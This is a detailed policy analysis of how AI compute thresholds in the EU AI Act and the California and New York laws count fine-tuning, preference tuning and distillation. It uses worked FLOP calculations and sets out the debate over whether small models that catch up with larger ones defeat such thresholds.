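In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

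The NCSC also judged that the attacks exploited known weaknesses, gave attackers no fundamentally new abilities and were easy to detect. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, but the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

CrowdStrike, a security company, is tracking dozens of groups that let AI agents make decisions. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes its analyst Eric Loui as saying older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many of these groups. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

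These cases show that models below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can do real damage. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 and the updated R1 each took less than half that much compute to train. The cases don't show that tiny models can do the same, because DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and some of the capability comes from the software around the model. Some attackers also used resold access to closed models, so open models can't account for the whole rise.

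### The harms that thresholds were meant for

The laws target a narrower set of harms than Puri does. The EU's AI Act ties its threshold to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Executive Order 14110 also covered synthetic media, but in provisions separate from its compute thresholds.

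Voice-cloning scams, automated propaganda and break-ins through unpatched software fall mostly outside that purpose, because a cheap model is good enough for them and a more capable one adds little. Together they may do enormous harm, but no threshold that spares ordinary users would prevent them.

Breaking into well-defended systems is closer to what lawmakers had in mind. The best models still have a clear lead there, as Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 shows. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC likewise expected that only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Defenders also improve, so attackers need ever greater ability.

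Biological weapons are harder to classify. The possible harm is as severe as any the laws address, but a novice would need only a fixed amount of help to make a known pathogen. At first, only the most capable models could offer that help, and a compute threshold would cover them. Later, smaller models may be able to offer it too. In July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

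## How current laws count tuning and distillation

Whether a compute threshold covers a small model depends partly on which operations the law counts. For a distilled model, the total could include the compute used to train the student, run the teacher, and train the teacher. In one example below, the three together are almost 40 times the student's training compute alone. Preference tuning raises the same question on a smaller scale.

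The EU has the most detailed rules on what to count. California's and New York's laws leave most of these questions open.

### The EU's presumption

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

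A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. It can make this argument in the notification it must send the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 Guidelines, the developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission sees them as a way to manage the risk and not as proof that there isn't any.

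The Commission also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A small model that only matches the best models of two years ago would therefore probably not count as having high-impact capabilities. So in many cases where a small model catches up with a larger one, the compute threshold has not failed by the Act's own standard.

The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria that include test results and number of users as well as compute. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

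The duty to notify applies only to developers whose models meet the compute threshold or come from a large enough modification of a systemic-risk model. A developer whose distilled model unexpectedly matches frontier models at 10²⁴ FLOP has no duty to report it, so designation depends on somebody noticing the model.

### Where one model ends and another begins

Developers keep changing a model after pretraining, so the European Commission also has to decide which changes produce a new model. Paragraph 23 of its Guidelines lists distillation among the techniques that make this difficult. The Commission therefore treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and any later development by the same developer as part of the same model. If a company preference-tunes one base model five times in a year, it still has one model with one running total of compute.

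It's less clear how this applies to distillation. A student with a large pretraining run of its own looks like a new model. But a developer can also remove some of a finished model's parameters and briefly train the rest to imitate the original, which looks more like further development of the same model. The Guidelines don't distinguish between these cases. If the student is legally the same model as its teacher, it shares the teacher's classification however little compute its own training took.

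A different rule applies when someone else modifies the model. An outsider becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties of its own, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses

M > C/3

where M is the compute used for the modification and C is the original model's training compute. The limit is relative because the same data takes more compute to learn from in a larger model. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP with 1 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10²³ with 400 billion.

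An outsider who modifies a systemic-risk model and passes the one-third limit takes on the full duties for such models, including notification. For other models, the outsider's duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the limit and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

Some outsiders won't know C or be able to estimate it. Their limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and otherwise a third of 10²³ FLOP (the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose at 10²³). This can make the rule much stricter. If the original took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider who knows that can use up to 2.7 × 10²⁴, but the limit for one who doesn't know and can't estimate it is 3.3 × 10²², which is 80 times lower.

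The one-third rule also leaves a narrow gap just below the threshold. When a developer builds on existing parameters, the Guidelines add the compute used to train those parameters to the new model's total. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second developer adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is above 10²⁵, but the second developer used less than a third of the original compute and so normally has no provider duties. The original developer didn't do the extra training and isn't responsible for it either. The gap exists only when the original model took more than 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because that amount plus a third of itself is exactly 10²⁵. The Commission could still hold the second developer responsible if the model had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only an indicator.

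### What goes into the total

Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory introduction, defines "cumulative" compute as covering compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated, such as a teacher model's answers.

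The European Commission's general rule, in Annex A.1 of the Guidelines, is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly updates the parameters, so supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning count.

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data isn't publicly accessible, and this includes compute used for discarded attempts. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

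The Commission lets developers leave out:

- training a teacher that they use for distillation
- training reward models and value models
- generating synthetic data that anyone can access
- tests of the finished model
- experiments that only teach the researchers something

With the reward model's pretraining included, the smallest InstructGPT model's total compute was about 1/24 of GPT-3's. Under the Guidelines' rule on reward models, it would be less than 1/125.

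For distillation, the exclusion covers the compute used to train the teacher but not the compute used to run it. When the teacher writes private training text, the rule on synthetic data clearly applies. The Guidelines don't mention a teacher that gives probabilities for existing text or text the student wrote. Running the teacher this way probably counts under the general rule, since the student learns from those probabilities.

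The exclusion for public data is practical because nobody can reliably distinguish synthetic text on the web from other text. But a developer could use it to lower a model's counted compute by publishing the teacher's output, without changing the training.

Developers may use an estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent, but they must document their assumptions.

### The Joint Research Centre's accounting rules

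In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues examine the same problem in more detail and propose three rules. The study gives the views of outside experts and isn't official policy.

1. Count all compute that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. For unclear cases, ask whether the computation updates those parameters, or whether it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If either answer is yes, it counts.
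2. Estimate the total both from the hardware and from the model's size and data, then take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. Estimates of 0.9 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP give 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.
3. Don't require detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

The question about the model's current state is meant to separate a model's own practice from ordinary training data. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in training and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would miss 99.8 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues count both steps because the games were useful mainly for the version of the program that played them. By the same logic, the compute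 a language model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning counts.

They work through the DPO stage of AllenAI's Tülu 405B. For each token, it takes the usual six operations per parameter, plus two to run the frozen copy of the starting model. The copy's probabilities are of little use for training any other model, so that compute counts too. With about 150 million tokens, the total is

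8 × 150 million × 405 billion ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

DPO raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Training the original model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80,000 times as much compute as DPO. Because DPO used far less than 20 percent of the total, it wouldn't need detailed tracking under Erben and colleagues' proposal. They acknowledge that tuning that uses so little compute can still strengthen specific capabilities that matter for systemic risk, so they would let the regulator ask for the details anyway.

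Erben and colleagues leave the answers and scores that other models generated for Tülu out of their count, as they would an ordinary dataset, because any developer could reuse them. This is the main difference between their count and the Guidelines.

| Activity | Commission's Guidelines | JRC study |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or preference-tuning the model | Counts | Counts |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if it stays fixed while the student trains |
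| Running a teacher to score the student's training text | Probably counts | Counts |
| Generating private training text | Counts, including discarded text | Doesn't count if other developers could reuse it |
| Generating public training text | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if other developers could reuse it |

Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data generation from the compute count, which is hard to reconcile with the Act because, as they recognise, Recital 111 names it. They argue that auditors can't easily tell which data is synthetic or which model made it. Counting this compute would also treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data elsewhere.

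Their treatment of distillation isn't fully consistent. If a fixed teacher gives probabilities for a fixed collection of text, those probabilities don't depend on the student, so another developer could reuse them. Their test seems to exclude the teacher's compute, yet they list this kind of distillation among the activities that count. They also say that accounting for distillation needs more work.

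Their case for leaving out the teacher's training is stronger. Even if every developer published its figures, nobody would know what share of a teacher's training compute to assign to a student. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed models with unpublished training compute.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

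According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Preference tuning therefore counts, as it does in the EU. But the definition doesn't mention teacher models, reward models or synthetic data, and has no equivalent of the one-third rule.

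California also has no way to designate a model below its threshold. A State Assembly committee analysis records that lawmakers excluded such models and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes annual recommendations, and the legislature would have to change the law. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

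New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, originally applied to models distilled from a frontier model as well as to frontier models themselves. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A distilled model was covered only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

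An amendment removed that clause, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million to train, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's definition now follows California's. Both states also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking on those duties. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

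The original clause would have missed much of the distillation that matters here. At the rental price Heim and Koessler use, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost roughly $1,400 at that price. The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" would also have been hard to apply to a student that nearly matches its teacher on mathematics but is far behind on facts.

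The revoked Executive Order 14110 had no separate rules for tuning or distillation. But as Erben and colleagues describe, it required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed. This requirement avoided the accounting problem because it applied to the hardware, whether the owner was training a teacher, a student or both.

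### The position in December 2026

| | Threshold | Later tuning | Teacher's training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Counts | Doesn't count | The Commission can enforce it |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts | No specific rule | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Follows California | No specific rule since the amendment | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | No specific rule | No specific rule | Revoked in January 2025 |

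The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

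According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the Guidelines aren't legally binding but will guide enforcement. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, so a court could reject the one-third rule or the exclusion for teachers. The Commission can also revise the Guidelines without new legislation.

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when developments such as better algorithms make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass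 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months.

### DPO on a model below the threshold

If a developer trains a 32-billion-parameter model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the figure for Qwen3-32B, and then applies DPO with as many tokens as AllenAI used for Tülu, the DPO adds 8 × 150 million × 32 billion, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The total still rounds to 7 × 10²⁴. To reach the EU threshold through DPO alone, the developer would need more than 11 trillion tokens of preference data.

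The compute count is therefore the same whether DPO makes the model slightly more polite or much more useful. In the EU, only designation could change the model's classification. In California, the model would be far below the threshold before and after DPO.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can push a model over the threshold because it uses a larger share of the compute. If tuning takes 20 percent of the total, as Erben and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining will exceed 10²⁵ in total. The Guidelines work as intended for models that start close to the threshold. Under them, developers should keep monitoring a model's total compute after pretraining and notify the Commission if it passes the threshold.

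### An outsider tuning a model above the threshold

AllenAI built Tülu on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The Guidelines' threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this case. The DPO stage used about 27,000 times less compute than that, so it wouldn't make AllenAI the provider of a new model.

The law still takes small modifications into account. The Commission adopted the one-third rule because an original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer should consider smaller changes in its own risk assessment. One way to do that is worst-case fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But the developer can't test every dataset that an outsider might use.

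The one-third limit is also high for reasoning training. If DeepSeek-R1's tuning took 20 percent of the total compute, it used only a quarter as much as pretraining. An outsider could tune someone else's base model the same way and stay under the limit, even though the tuning would turn a text predictor into a reasoning model. To cover such a case, the Commission would have to rely on its broader test of a significant change in capabilities.

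California's law is less clear about an outsider who tunes a model that already exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The tuned version's total includes the original training run, so it seems to qualify as a frontier model. It is uncertain whether someone who did a ten-thousandth of that training counts as its developer. Even if so, the revenue test would exempt a small company or research institute from the heaviest duties.

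### A lab distilling its own model

Suppose a lab trains a 14-billion-parameter student model on 15 trillion tokens. Its teacher has 400 billion parameters, all active on every token, and was also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher outputs its probabilities for every token the student sees.

| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 14 billion × 15 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
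| Running the teacher over the student's text | 2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |

The student's own training uses about an eighth of the EU threshold's compute, but adding the teacher's scoring brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The JRC study would count the scoring, and the Guidelines probably would too, so the lab would have to notify the Commission. If a court decided that scoring existing text didn't count, the student would be far below the threshold. Neither approach counts the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher.

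The lab could also have the teacher write text for the student. Generating 4.3 billion tokens, about as many as in DeepSeek's set, would take 2 × 400 billion × 4.3 billion, or 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 0.3 percent of the compute used to train the student. Even if the lab discarded nine answers out of ten, generation would take under 3 percent, and the student would stay well below the threshold.

A lab that wanted to keep scoring every token could use a teacher that activates fewer parameters. One with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-R1, would add only 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student exceeds the threshold only if the teacher activates more than about 290 billion parameters per token, which is unusual. Still, a detail that has little to do with how dangerous the student is can determine whether it exceeds the threshold.

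All of this assumes the student is a new model. If the lab made it by removing parameters from the teacher, the student's total under the Guidelines would include the compute used to train the parameters it kept, so it would start above the threshold. The Commission might also treat the student as a later stage of the same model.

Keeping a teacher model private may not exempt it from the AI Act. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models never released publicly. The Guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. Using a teacher to train a student that the company then sells might qualify, but the Guidelines don't give that example. If it does, the company would have duties for the teacher even when it has none for the student.

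### Training on text from another company's model

A company can get much of the same benefit without owning a teacher model. Suppose it trains its own 14-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, then pays another company for 4.3 billion tokens written by a 400-billion-parameter model. If the text isn't public, the Guidelines count the compute used to generate it, even though the other company ran the model, so the buyer has to add 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to a total of 1.3 × 10²⁴.

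The buyer may not know how large the seller's model is or how many answers the seller discarded. Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware-based estimate isn't possible for a closed model, because the customer has no access to the machines. These gaps hardly matter in this example, because the permitted error of 30 percent is almost 4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 100 times the compute used to generate the text. The buyer would need about 11 trillion tokens from the seller's model to reach the threshold.

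Under the JRC study's rules, the compute used to generate the text wouldn't count, because the seller could supply the same text to other customers. California's definition includes the compute for fine-tuning on the text but doesn't mention the compute for generating it. The buyer doesn't count the seller's pretraining under any of these systems, though that pretraining could easily have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

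DeepSeek's student models learned from text written by a larger teacher model, and they improved most on contest mathematics. This form of distillation has produced some of the clearest gains in capability, but it adds almost nothing to the compute count. Having a teacher score every token of pretraining data can push a student over the threshold, whether or not it makes the student much more capable.

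## Whether the evidence defeats compute thresholds

Tuning and distillation can make a model much more capable while hardly changing its compute count. Critics often cite this as proof that compute thresholds don't work. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. Tuned or distilled small models match large ones.
2. They match them in the abilities that lawmakers wanted the thresholds to track.
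3. They stay below the threshold even if the count includes all the compute they depend on.
4. The large models they match are today's best, not last year's.

If all four are true, the thresholds miss models they should catch. But all four have to be true of the same model, and most of the well-known results satisfy only one or two.

### Testing the premises

Small models clearly match larger ones at some things. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives several examples, including Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but took only five times as much compute, about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it was trained on just 3.5 trillion tokens. Both models are below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. So are both models in the InstructGPT comparison, since the larger one, GPT-3, took about a thirtieth of that.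 These results show that compute is an unreliable way to rank models, but they don't show that a model below a threshold has matched one above it.

Few of the matches involve the rare and severe dangers that worried lawmakers. Preference tuning mostly made people like the small models' answers more, and DeepSeek's distilled models did best at contest mathematics. The closest match on a relevant ability is the version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI tuned for biology, which scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Similar tuning for hacking helped very little.

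Whether a small model stays below the threshold can depend on what the count includes. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train, according to a 2025 post by writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Including the teacher's training brings the total to at least 103 percent, so distillation saved no training compute for a developer who didn't already have the teacher.

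A fuller count of compute wouldn't change the legal position of many small models, though. The same post estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. Adding that brings phi-4 to about 10²⁴ FLOP, still a tenth of the EU threshold. It could reach the threshold only if the count also included the training of its teacher, GPT-4o.

Models that catch up have generally matched the frontier of several months earlier. The lag may be growing for Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that they may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. If losing access to stronger models slows these developers down, they were partly relying on those models to keep up.

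The table applies the premises to four of the strongest cases. It includes Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though their parameter counts aren't small, because thresholds are based on compute.

| Model | What it matched | Below 10²⁵ FLOP? | Age of the model it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, in people's preferences | Yes, and so was GPT-3 | About two years |
| gpt-oss-120b, tuned for biology | o3, on average over four biology tests | Probably, leaving out any teacher | Four months |
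| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5, to within 2 points on Epoch AI's index | Yes, leaving out any teacher | Five months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, on three hacking ranges | Not published | About five months |

Kimi K2.5 comes closest to satisfying all four premises. It used about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute and got nearly the same general score. But it came out five months after GPT-5, and a score that combines many tests is only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities.

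Distilled models also pose a problem for the critics, because if the teacher is above the threshold, the law could already have covered the ability in the teacher. But in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the law firm Fenwick describes a possible loophole in which a company trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only a student that is nearly as capable and below 10²⁵ FLOP. Fenwick doubts this would work in the EU, because the AI Act also lets the Commission classify models by their capabilities.

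### Critics of compute as a measure

Hooker's main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so a fixed number will soon be wrong wherever policymakers set it. This objection doesn't depend on any particular small model. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs all change how much ability a developer gets from each operation. Hooker adds that policymakers did not explain why they chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

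Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the objection itself. Hooker contrasts a 2012 Google system that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with one from a year later that needed two cores and four graphics chips. A graphics chip performs far more operations per second than a processor core, so the large saving in hardware doesn't show how many operations the second system saved. Hooker also points out that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data at scales far below either threshold. This is a fault in the thresholds only if lawmakers meant them to deal with toxic text and privacy.

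The point about prediction is stronger, but it also partly supports thresholds. If nobody knows which abilities the next large model will have, that's a reason to distrust the exact threshold, but also to test the model.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the laws depend on the assumption that developers can only make better models through ever larger pretraining runs. If that holds, few companies can take part, and a government can monitor or restrict them by controlling access to those runs. Caputo saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to having models reason at the time of use.

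By the end of 2026 this looked partly right. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Both companies' losses have fallen over time, so pretraining has kept improving, whether through more compute or better methods. But Kaplan also notes that these losses don't reflect reinforcement learning, so a measure based on pretraining alone would miss that stage. The EU and California count later training too, so compute that shifts from pretraining to reinforcement learning still counts towards their thresholds.

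The evidence does make total training compute harder to interpret, as researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explain. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. The researchers say regulators' counts now tend to miss compute used for distillation teachers, synthetic data and reward models, although the EU does count some synthetic data. The researchers also object to counting all operations equally. Their best guess is that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 with less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest MATH problems. Using the same compute for more pretraining would barely have changed either score.

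This undercounting matters most for base models below a threshold. If pretraining alone takes a model past 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU presumption applies with or without reasoning training. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero is an example of a model that started below that threshold. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 10 to 71 percent using a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The total was about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold.

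The problem may shrink as reasoning training grows. According to a 2025 estimate, developers were increasing the compute they used for it tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining, and it could soon make up most of the total. A law that counts this compute would then cover more reasoning models. But models trained with the same total compute could still have very different abilities, depending on how developers divided it between pretraining and reasoning training.

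Inference compute is a more basic problem, because a developer or user can add it after training has ended. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold now in law.

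For a model with 30 billion active parameters, ten thousand times the compute of a 1,000-token answer is only about half an hour's work for one A100 chip at its full rated speed. That would be far too expensive for every question that millions of customers ask, but it is affordable for a handful of important questions, and an attacker may have only one.

Ord's rule is an average, and the factor ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the underlying studies. Many methods reach a plateau, after which more inference compute adds nothing. Ord expects the largest gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This fits the results for small reasoning models, but it makes the rule a poor guide to laboratory advice.

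Counting inference compute toward a threshold would change what the law regulates. As Ord explains, a training threshold applies to the model, while a threshold that included inference would depend on what each user did with the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing system of compute thresholds is based on training and that none attaches a duty to inference.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), Dean Ball objects that thresholds give AI developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because compute costs money. He compares the thresholds with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly if they hold more capital. Banks, unlike AI developers with compute, generally want more capital despite the extra rules because they want to grow.

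That extra reason is probably weak except near the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well trim it to avoid the EU's duties. One planning 10²⁶ would have to cut its compute by nine-tenths, and with the same methods it would get a worse model. Heim and Koessler also distinguish evasion from ordinary efficiency gains, which would happen without any law. Those gains still make a threshold out of date.

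Ball also describes a dilemma that is harder to answer. If a government keeps raising the threshold to follow the frontier, the law applies only to the largest companies, which already test their models, and smaller companies soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If the government leaves the threshold where it is, the law gradually covers much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶.

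### A threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these facts. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk and that better methods will make it cruder. They therefore want a threshold to serve mainly as an "initial filter" that picks out models for notification, testing and risk assessment. The safety measures a developer has to take should then depend on the test results. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, such as protecting the model from theft, but should drop any that turn out to be unnecessary.

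This follows from a general rule that the cruder a regulatory measure is, the milder and more provisional the duties that depend on it should be. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the site in detail only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform does not become harmful just by reaching that number.

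Heim and Koessler argue that Hooker overlooks the role of thresholds as a filter and misdescribes the laws. Their reply is fair where Hooker treats a threshold as a judgment of how dangerous a model is. California's SB 53 in particular fits the description of a filter. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (Transformer, 2024) makes a practical case for keeping them. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, so someone has to decide which models to test. Without a threshold, a government would have to require the tests for every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such risk, and start-ups would be least able to afford them. Other filters, such as the number of users, often apply too late.

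The essay proposes that a government set the threshold above the compute of existing models that it knows to be safe and below that of the next generation. Developers would test each model that crosses the threshold, and if they found nothing dangerous, the government would raise it again. The procedure targets what the essay calls "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that no model has yet but that one may soon have. The essay assumes that those abilities will appear first in the models with the most training compute. Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind also expect this to remain likely, despite their criticisms of the compute count.

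Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is out of date. They gave this advice because scaling laws describe only pretraining, later stages usually take about 1 percent as much compute, and counting those stages would require developers to recalculate after every round of tuning. The largest share they knew of for a general model was about 14 percent. DeepSeek-R1 has since passed that, and reasoning training now produces many of the abilities that worry regulators. They did expect regulators to allow for later improvements when setting the threshold. If tuning can improve a model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 20, the top of the range they cite, a regulator worried about abilities that normally take 10²⁶ FLOP would set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁴.

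The filter argument also addresses only half of the complaint about crude measurement. If a threshold picks out a harmless model, the developer only runs some unnecessary tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, there are no tests to correct the mistake. Small models that match large ones are a problem of the second kind, so defenders of thresholds also need to explain why missing those models is acceptable.

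### Finding the first model or every model

Whether the evidence defeats compute thresholds depends on what a government wants the threshold for. If a dangerous ability had first appeared in GPT-5 and then, five months later, in Kimi K2.5, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

The threshold worked if its purpose was to find the first model with the ability. The regulator would have learned about the danger from GPT-5's tests, with five months to warn hospitals or get software companies to fix their products before an open-weight model had the same ability. The threshold missed Kimi K2.5, but by then the regulator would already have known about the danger. If the purpose was to place duties on every such model, however, the threshold failed when Kimi K2.5 came out and would keep failing as more developers caught up.

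Much of the dispute comes from people assuming different purposes for thresholds. Transformer's essay defends using them to identify the next few frontier models, and its closing note sets aside what to do when dangerous abilities reach smaller models. Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) accepts thresholds for the "contingent and transitory need" of getting the leading companies to tell the government about their plans, but objects to using them for anything more lasting or more costly. The two hardly disagree about whether a threshold can identify the next few frontier models.

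Supporters of using compute to regulate AI also expected small models to catch up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that progress in hardware and software will make many such measures less effective over time, because a given ability will keep getting cheaper to reach. A threshold meant to give early warning therefore gives warnings that are useful only for a limited time.

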